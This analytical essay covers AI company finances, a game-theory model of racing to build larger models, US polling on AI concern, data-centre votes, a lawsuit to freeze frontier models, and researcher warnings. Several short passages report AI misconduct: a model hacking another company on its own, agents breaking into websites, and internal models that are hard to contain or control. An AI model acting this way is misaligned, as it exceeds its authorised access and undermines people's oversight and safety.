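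However, serving users costs money, and the cost grows with use. Anthropic's operating expenses rose by 65% in the third quarter, faster than its revenue. The company mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term deals. Meta has a similar problem with Muse, its personal agent, which it describes as very compute-intensive to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Until companies make gains like that, extra users could increase their losses.

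Companies may also hope to charge later for what they now give away. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it, up 54% from a year earlier. Most of the tools are free or nearly free. A company that captured a fifth of that value would earn about $34 billion a year, though competitors' free models would make that hard.

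### What investors expect

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It was the largest initial public offering on record, with a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The company ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors will pay that much only if they expect the company to become several times larger, and it would be hard to grow that fast with models that had stopped improving.

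Shareholders have less formal power over Anthropic than over most companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, and the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Outside investors therefore can't force a faster schedule by voting. They can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic and reduce the value of the stock it uses to pay staff.

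### Bills that are already due

By the end of September, Anthropic had also promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, the total is about 13 times a year's revenue, and the first year's payments slightly exceed a year's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for compute.

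Anthropic can pay for now because its revenue is growing quickly and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But the later payments depend on much higher revenue, which gives the company a strong reason to keep producing models that people will pay more for.

Training the next model can also look cheap when a company has to pay for the chips anyway. Suppose a company owes $10 billion for chips next year, whether or not it uses them. A training run on those chips would cost another $1 billion in electricity and staff, and should bring in $3 billion. Spending $11 billion to earn $3 billion would have been foolish before the company signed the contract, but now that it has signed, it is $2 billion better off if it goes ahead. The effect is weaker when chips are scarce, because the company could use them to serve customers or rent them out. It would be strongest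 in a slump, when nobody else wanted the chips.

The largest technology companies have made commitments on the same scale. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Together they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Google alone has $924 billion in future purchase commitments.

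This spending has used up most of the spare cash these companies produce. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell to $62 billion over the latest 12 months, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon told analysts that it could fund its plan and expected to spend "meaningfully more in 2027".

Capital spending is only indirect evidence that companies plan larger models. Amazon's total of $78.7 billion for the quarter included $51.1 billion for its cloud business, and companies use their data centres much of the time to run existing models. They could stop making models larger and still fill their data centres if enough people wanted to use the current models.

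### Fear of falling behind

A laboratory that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties each do what is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An example with two firms and invented numbers shows when the comparison fits.

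Suppose each of two firms can build a larger model at a cost of 10. With probability $p$ the model is a leap forward, and otherwise it earns nothing. A leap is worth 60 to a firm that builds alone, or 25 to each firm if both build. A firm that holds back while its rival makes a leap loses 20. Both firms use the same method and face the same unknown limit, so if both build, both make the leap or neither does.

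| | Expected result | If $p$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one builds: the builder | 60$p$ − 10 | 8 |
| Only one builds: the other firm | −20$p$ | −6 |
| Both build | 25$p$ − 10 each | −2.5 each |

When $p$ is 0.3, a firm gets 8 by building and 0 by waiting if its rival holds back. If the rival builds, the firm loses 2.5 by building and 6 by waiting. Building is better either way, so both firms build and each expects to lose 2.5, although neither would lose anything if both waited.

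To find the full range, compare the results for any $p$. When the rival holds back, building pays if $60p - 10$ is above zero, which means $p$ above about 0.17. When the rival builds, it pays if

$$25p - 10 > -20p$$

which means $p$ above 10/45, or about 0.22. But two builders expect to make a profit only if $25p$ is more than 10, so $p$ has to be above 0.40. Between about 0.22 and 0.40, both build although both would do better if neither did. Throughout that range, each firm thinks the larger model will probably fail.

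Both firms would do better if they knew before spending anything whether a leap was possible. They would both build when it was, gaining 15 each, and save their money when it wasn't. With $p$ at 0.3, each firm would gain 4.5 on average, compared with an expected loss of 2.5 when they have to guess.

The dilemma also depends heavily on how much a firm actually loses by falling behind, assumed here to be 20. If that loss were zero, a firm whose rival was building would build too only when $p$ was above 0.40, and both would then expect to profit.

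There is some evidence that falling behind harms companies less than they fear. Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in a quarter when its models were relatively weak. *America First*, a newsletter essay, describes Chinese laboratories that lag the frontier by only months while using less compute. They evidently have a business, or at least backers, without leading. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a lead of a few months could keep growing, and falling behind would do much more harm than it has so far.

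The dilemma also disappears if the companies are optimistic enough. A company that puts $p$ at 0.6 expects to profit even if its rival builds too, so it isn't trapped into building. Companies that believe their own forecasts may be in this position. If so, the prisoner's dilemma describes their critics' view of the race better than their own.

### What a verified agreement would change

A promise not to build wouldn't help the two firms on its own. When $p$ is 0.3, a firm that secretly breaks the agreement expects to gain 8, and a firm that suspects cheating does better by building too.

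If each firm can see what the other is doing and can respond in time, neither can build in secret, so the choice is between both building and neither building. When $p$ is below 0.40, both firms prefer that neither builds, and an agreement not to build needs no outside enforcement. If a firm can't respond in time, the agreement needs a penalty. An inspector who always catches cheating would have to impose a fine above 8, and one who catches it half the time would need a fine above 16.

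Verification has to cover everyone who could make the leap. If two firms hold back and a third doesn't, those two may still suffer the loss they were trying to avoid. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic holds that most pacing measures have to apply across the industry. *America First* offers a more hopeful view of outsiders. If Chinese open models owe part of their ability to training on the output of American models, slowing the American companies would also slow the Chinese ones, though nobody knows how large that part is.

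Above 0.40, the firms gain nothing from an agreement, so someone else would have to impose it. There could be good reasons to do so, because the example includes only the firms' profits and leaves out the harm a dangerous model could do to the public. It also leaves out what customers would gain from a better model, which is why competition authorities are usually suspicious when rivals agree to hold back.

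### Customers who need nothing better

Growth in model size could also stop because nobody wants to pay for it. Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, compares language models with airliners. By the mid-1960s, planes had been getting faster and larger for years, and Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to its planned supersonic airliner. About 60 years later, most large airliners still look like the 747. Supersonic airliners were possible, but halving Atlantic crossing times wasn't worth the extra cost, inconvenience and noise.

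Raffel suspects that many uses of AI have already reached this point. People who want a taco recipe don't need a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. He also retells a story by the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small fault in a user interface. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then fixed the fault by changing two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better.

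The comparison shows that progress can stop well short of any technical limit. If companies stopped enlarging their models because customers wouldn't pay, a graph of loss might flatten just as it would if the method had reached its limit, and outsiders could easily confuse the two causes.

The comparison with airliners is less convincing as a forecast, because a faster plane takes passengers to the same place, while a more capable model can do work that a weaker one can't do at all. AI agents still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so many paying customers need something better. AI companies are also their own customers, because they use their best models for research, whereas Boeing could not use a faster airliner to design the next one.

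Cheap open models put more immediate pressure on the largest ones. Raffel cites reports that recent open models, with good supporting software, are useful coding agents that run on modest home computers and come close to the best closed models of late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, and at constant prices, a result that takes $10 billion of computing today would cost about $1.25 billion in two years.

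Cheap imitation reduces what a company can earn from a leap, but it also makes falling behind less costly. If it halves all the gains and losses in the two-firm example except the cost of building, both firms build only if $p$ is above 0.44, up from 0.22, but they don't expect to profit until $p$ is above 0.80. Cheap copies would discourage companies from building some larger models, but firms that did race would be more likely to lose money.

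### When the money runs short

Raffel quotes an Epoch AI estimate that training costs are growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a cost of $10 billion would reach $1.25 trillion in three years, more than Fitzgerald expects the four technology companies to spend together in 2027. Even if larger models keep getting better, costs can't grow this fast for much longer unless revenue also grows at an extraordinary pace.

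Investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip-makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters listed worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

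Two weeks after the worst day, Anthropic held the largest share sale in history. Investors evidently hadn't given up on AI. But the technology companies have much less spare cash than a year ago, so a long fall in share prices would hurt their plans more than it would have in 2025.

The AI100 panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". Constantin reports that the panel could not find an effect of AI in figures for the whole economy or in companies' returns, although Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025. Anthropic's adjusted profit is one exception, but a company that sells AI can do well even if its customers have not yet benefited. Returns may still come, because a data centre built this year should earn money for several years. Google expects its servers to last six. If the returns don't appear by the time the servers need replacing, companies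 will find it much harder to fund the next, larger set.

Some companies might even earn more if everyone slowed down. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and brings in $2 billion a month after the cost of serving users. The company makes a total profit of $2 billion if a better model replaces it after six months, and $14 billion if the replacement comes after a year. A company with this incentive to support pacing can still be right about the dangers.

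A company gains from waiting only if its competitors wait too, since otherwise its customers would still leave after six months. Chip companies would lose orders during a slowdown. Cloud companies might have trouble filling the data centres they are already building, and laboratories trying to catch up would stay behind for longer.

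## How public concern has grown

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, but most Americans would like the whole industry to slow down. Their unease began well before the models of 2026. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked random samples of adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the results:

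| | More excited | More concerned | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

The share of adults who are concerned rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has barely changed since. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes after 2023 may be due to chance. In 2021 Pew worded the question a little differently and added a short description of AI, but that doesn't explain the rise, which came between two later surveys with the same wording.

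Gallup asks Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, that share changed much more, rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Since the overall share is almost the same as in 2023, older adults must on average have become slightly less negative over those three years.

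Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. The figure was 53% in September, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Fear of extinction has not risen as steadily. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults that November, 43% were. A year later, 36% expressed concern in response to a nearly identical question, in a survey of 1,110 adults described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly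 likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

Americans are more worried about AI than they were five years ago, but most of the rise in general concern happened in a few months of 2023.

### How the question changes the answer

In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. "Could potentially threaten" is a much weaker phrase than YouGov's "will cause the end", so more people can agree with it, and the 27-point difference from YouGov's 46% doesn't measure how much fear of extinction has grown.

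"Concerned" is ambiguous too. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of human extinction might reasonably be very concerned, because the outcome is so bad. Someone who puts the chance at 20% might answer "somewhat" because they try not to think about it. An older YouGov poll asked instead how likely various things were to wipe out humanity, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore counts people who take the danger seriously, whether or not they expect it to happen.

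Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data to see how much the wording of questions affects the answers. He used only surveys of randomly selected people and excluded panels that anyone can join, because their results can be very inaccurate. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%.

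All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the margins varied widely. Results from four of the surveys are below. The Annenberg figures, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, are for AI's effect on the United States over the next decade.

| 2026 survey | Negative | Positive | Negative answers for each positive one |
|---|---|---|---|
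| Pew, June | 52% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Gallup, May | 39% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 42% | 17% | 2.5 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% | 34% | 1.6 |

Much of the difference comes from the middle answer. Pew and Gallup offer one, which 37% and 52% of people choose, respectively, while Quinnipiac makes people pick a side. To match Quinnipiac's result, 16 points of Gallup's middle group would have to move to the negative side and 25 to the positive. The questions differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that people who say "equal amounts" are more hopeful than the lopsided ratios of negative to positive answers imply.

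The fifth survey, by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, let respondents give stronger answers. In it, 17% said AI was "extremely bad" for society, and 2% said it was "extremely good".

People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 40% of respondents expected AI's effect on society over 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. For the effect on themselves, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive.

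Questions about speed give steadier results. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026) and Fox News asked similar questions earlier in the year:

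| | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January (registered voters) | 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, early May | 71% | not given | 2% |
| YouGov, end of May | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Its "too fast" figure is still almost the same as AP-NORC's, so the unsure option seems to have drawn mainly from the other two answers. YouGov's two polls, taken three weeks apart, differ by six points, which shows how much a slightly different question or sample can matter. No series here is long enough to tell whether the share of people who think AI is moving too fast has grown.

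Other poll questions are worded to strongly favor one answer. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) covers a poll in which 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", but few people would oppose getting it right. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a fairer choice, between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten voters chose careful development, but they had no option in between.

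### Jobs, electricity and survival

Worry about jobs shows the clearest recent rise. Three pollsters found an increase when each repeated its own earlier questions. The Quinnipiac figures come from GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026).

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64% in August 2024 | 71% in June 2026 |
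| Fewer US jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | 73% in 2025 | 79% in May 2026 |
| Fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |
| Own job will become obsolete (Quinnipiac) | 21% in April 2025 | 30% in March 2026 |

More than twice as many people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs as expect to lose their own. Some may be too optimistic about their prospects, but someone who believes AI will eliminate a tenth of all jobs can still reasonably expect to keep theirs.

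In March 2026, YouGov found that 84% of respondents were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. These are the best recent figures on misinformation, but they cover technology in general, so they don't show how much of the worry is due to AI.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, which Texas Scorecard (2026) summarises, 65% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community. The most common reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%).

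CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it by themselves.

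The same poll found little trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% of respondents trusted them a lot and 21% trusted them some, while 45% did not trust them at all. Most respondents (86%) supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. When asked what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

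Two advocacy groups have published polls about more advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 adults. A majority expected people to develop superhuman AI, and just under two thirds wanted developers to wait until someone had proved it safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control. Both groups want stricter rules and chose the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion, but the results point in the same direction as Quinnipiac's.

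### Do people worry about the unknown limit?

These polls don't measure how much of the concern comes from not knowing where AI will stop improving. Electricity bills would go up near a new data centre even if everyone knew that AI had reached its limit, and a translator could lose work to models that already exist. Fear for human survival depends more on future models, but people might hold it because they confidently expect superhuman AI, rather than because they are unsure about the limit.

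In the YouGov poll that found 71% saying AI was moving too fast, 51% also said it was moving faster than they had expected, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. A slight majority said the same in the March Quinnipiac University Poll. People who have underestimated AI have good reason to doubt their expectations about what comes next. But surprise doesn't necessarily mean worry, and neither poll asked how far people thought AI could go.

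Our World in Data (2026) tracks another YouGov question, on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. This is closer to asking about a limit, but it measures what people expect rather than how they feel about it.

A pollster could test how much uncertainty about AI's limits contributes to public concern by randomly dividing a sample into thirds. The pollster would ask the first group to suppose that AI will never get better than it is today, the second that it will certainly surpass people at nearly everything, and the third that experts don't know which will happen. Everyone would then say how concerned they are. If the third group were about as worried as the second, uncertainty would explain much of the concern. If most people in the first group were as worried as everyone else, the debate about limits would have little to do with public opinion.

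### More worry in richer countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it surveyed (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). It calls the exception the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more afraid of what AI will do (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

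Ipsos found a similar pattern in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranks the United States among the most pessimistic countries. Most Americans thought AI's present effect on society was mixed, while 35% thought it was negative and 10% thought it was positive.

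The countries that use AI most are among the more fearful, so unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for the worry. The older YouGov poll found the same pattern within the United States, where 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

One guess is that people in poorer countries see more to gain, for instance where doctors and teachers are scarce, while rich countries have more office jobs to lose. Comparisons between countries are always a little unreliable, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are more urban and better educated than average, and words such as "nervous" don't translate perfectly. Still, two large pollsters found broadly the same divide.

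### Does concern follow capability?

It is tempting to say that people worry more because AI keeps getting better. Pew's series supports this for 2023 and contradicts it afterwards.

Pew's December 2022 survey, taken about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, found almost no change in concern from 2021. By the next survey, many more people had heard of ChatGPT or tried it, GPT-4 had come out, and prominent AI researchers had publicly warned of human extinction. Concern jumped, but the two surveys don't show how much of the increase was due to the models and how much to the warnings and news coverage.

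AI then improved far more than it had in those eight months, as developers added reasoning and as models took on much longer tasks. But Pew's figure was 52% in 2026, the same as in 2023.

The question may partly explain this, because it can saturate as a benchmark does. Someone who felt slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Gallup's question has the same weakness, as does any question that records which way people lean but not how strongly.

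Incidents might affect public concern more than benchmark scores do. In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into another AI company on its own, and other AI agents broke into companies and government websites. Quinnipiac asked about harm from AI in daily life before and after that summer, and the answers hardly changed. Fear of extinction may have risen. In March, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that some technology would end the human race. In September, when YouGov asked about AI alone, the share was slightly higher even among conservatives. But naming AI could itself bring the danger to mind, so comparing the two polls is a poor way to measure change.

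The political divide is a stronger reason to doubt that AI's capability fully explains the rise in concern. Liberals and conservatives can use the same chatbots, yet since 2023 concern about extinction has risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly at all among conservatives. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. President Trump favours rapid development, which may influence his supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Differences between countries are also a reason for doubt, since people in Asia and Latin America have access to many of the same models as Americans.

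Worry about jobs is a better candidate. It rose in all three American series while models got better at office work, and especially among young adults, who are starting their careers. In Gallup's poll, the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. However, most of these comparisons have only two or three readings, so anything else that increased over the same period, such as the number of articles about AI and jobs, would match them just as well.

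### From opinion to votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of the contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments. Elsewhere, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. In most of the remaining contests, they presumably rejected proposals that would have helped data centres.

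Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A site within that limit would have been slightly too small for Meta's training run of Llama 3.1 405B, and today's largest sites use far more power.

The 40-to-1 result overstates national opposition, because a town is most likely to hold a vote where residents are already angry about a proposed site. Voters complained mostly about water, electricity, land and noise. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure. People can object to a noisy data centre nearby without having an opinion about superintelligence. But the votes could still slow frontier AI. Companies can build in other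 towns or countries, but if enough places refuse, new data centres will take longer to build.

How much AI affects people's choice of candidate is harder to judge. Someone may tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast and then vote on prices or health care. Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his Senate campaign in Ohio and won. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones. That suggests the issue can help a candidate, but Democrats did well across the country that day, so Brown might have won without it. Neither party seems to have a clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job.

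Opinion that is broad but not very deep can change quickly. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, pollsters compared AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. One of the pollsters worries that AI, too, will become a leading issue only after a crisis.

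### The attempt to stop development in court

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups include Public Citizen, a long-established consumer organisation, and the Alliance for Secure AI.

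The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which is normally used against dishonest or illegal business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Unlike the votes on data centres, the lawsuit is directly about how far AI might go.

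The unknown limit helps the plaintiffs because a company can't easily promise that its next model will be safe if nobody can say what it will be able to do. But a judge may hesitate to ban a product because of harm that nobody can predict, so the plaintiffs also point to things that have already happened, such as cyberattacks by AI systems. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims, and none of the companies had filed a response.

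The lawsuit is weak evidence of general opinion, because four organisations can bring a case whether or not the public agrees with them. Much of the complaint's evidence of the danger comes from warnings by the companies' own executives.

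## Why people who build AI are worried, and how they propose to set the pace

The plaintiffs could quote executives because people in the industry have been warning about their own work for years. In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, signed it, as did Elon Musk, who founded an AI company of his own the same year. No leading laboratory announced a pause. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

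In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stricter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, but the heads of the three companies did not.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the next appeal, a letter from late July 2026 signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

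Each appeal faced the problem of where to set a limit. The 2023 letter set it at GPT-4, an existing model, which was simple but arbitrary, since nobody knew whether danger began just above GPT-4 or far above it. A ban on superintelligence would cover what people fear, but a company finds out what a model can do only after training it. The employees set no limit and asked for the means to set one later.

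### What researchers answered in surveys

Only people who agree with an open letter sign it, so surveys are a better guide to what researchers think in general. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They got 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%, and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

The survey asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high figures. Another group of respondents gave a median of 10% to a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Taken literally, these medians are inconsistent, since losing control is only one of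 the ways AI could cause extinction. The answers are better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic about the future, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% preferred the current speed. Researchers in 2023 were much less likely to favor slower progress than the American public is now.

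Pew surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in late 2024, choosing them from the authors and speakers at AI conferences. 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned. The results represent only the experts who responded, and the question wasn't about extinction. Both surveys are too old to show what researchers think of the models of 2026 or the incidents that summer.

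The most recent evidence about staff is less systematic. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, which have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

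"Many" employees could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it, and frightened employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But they have seen models that outsiders haven't, so their fear deserves some weight even if they are a minority. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would protect customers, but as Anthropic points out, it doesn't make a model safe. A company that uses a model for its own research gives it access to the code and computers that produce its successor.

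### Why not knowing the limit is a safety problem

The worry about safeguards can be set out in steps:

1. A company can forecast the loss of its next model but not which abilities will come with it.
2. It discovers those abilities by testing the model after training, and people discover more of them in use.
3. Safeguards take time. Staff have to build monitors, secure computers and test both, and they can only practise on models that already exist.
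4. Since nobody knows where improvement will stop, nobody can say how strong a system the safeguards will eventually have to withstand.

The result may be a safeguard built for a weaker system than the one that arrives. Suppose a team takes nine months to develop a monitor for agents with a time horizon of 27 hours, METR's latest figure. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will be 66 hours when the monitor is ready. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 153 hours. The team could aim higher from the start, but it has no 153-hour agent to test on and doesn't know which horizon to aim for.

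Knowing the limit would make it much easier to prepare for more capable models. If models were sure to stop improving slightly above their present level, safety staff could design for that level, as engineers design a bridge for the heaviest lorry the law allows. If everyone knew that the limit was far above human ability, the danger would be greater, but nobody would spend time arguing about whether to prepare for it.

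AI companies promise, roughly, to test each new model and hold it back if it looks dangerous. If that worked, they wouldn't need to know the limit in advance. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing models partly by upper bounds on the risk. If a model fails an easy version of a dangerous task, it presumably can't do the hard version. That argument works well until models pass the easy tests, and then the company needs a harder test or another reason to think the model is safe. The essay suggests measuring models on problems that no one has solved, but a model may be dangerous even if it fails them, and a success would only reveal an ability the model already had.

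Testing therefore protects the public only if the company tests the model before anyone uses it, finds the serious problems and is willing to lose money by delaying the release. A slower pace makes all three more likely.

### The case that institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital that gets access to a better model still has to decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator.

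They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a program can check and its performance on open-ended work, which fits the results on Epoch AI's own tasks. They favour reforming institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

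This is a good answer to anyone who predicts mass unemployment from benchmark results. It also suggests a way to act without knowing the limit, because some precautions help at almost any level of ability. For example, fixing software vulnerabilities makes an attack harder whether the attacker is an amateur or a model far stronger than today's.

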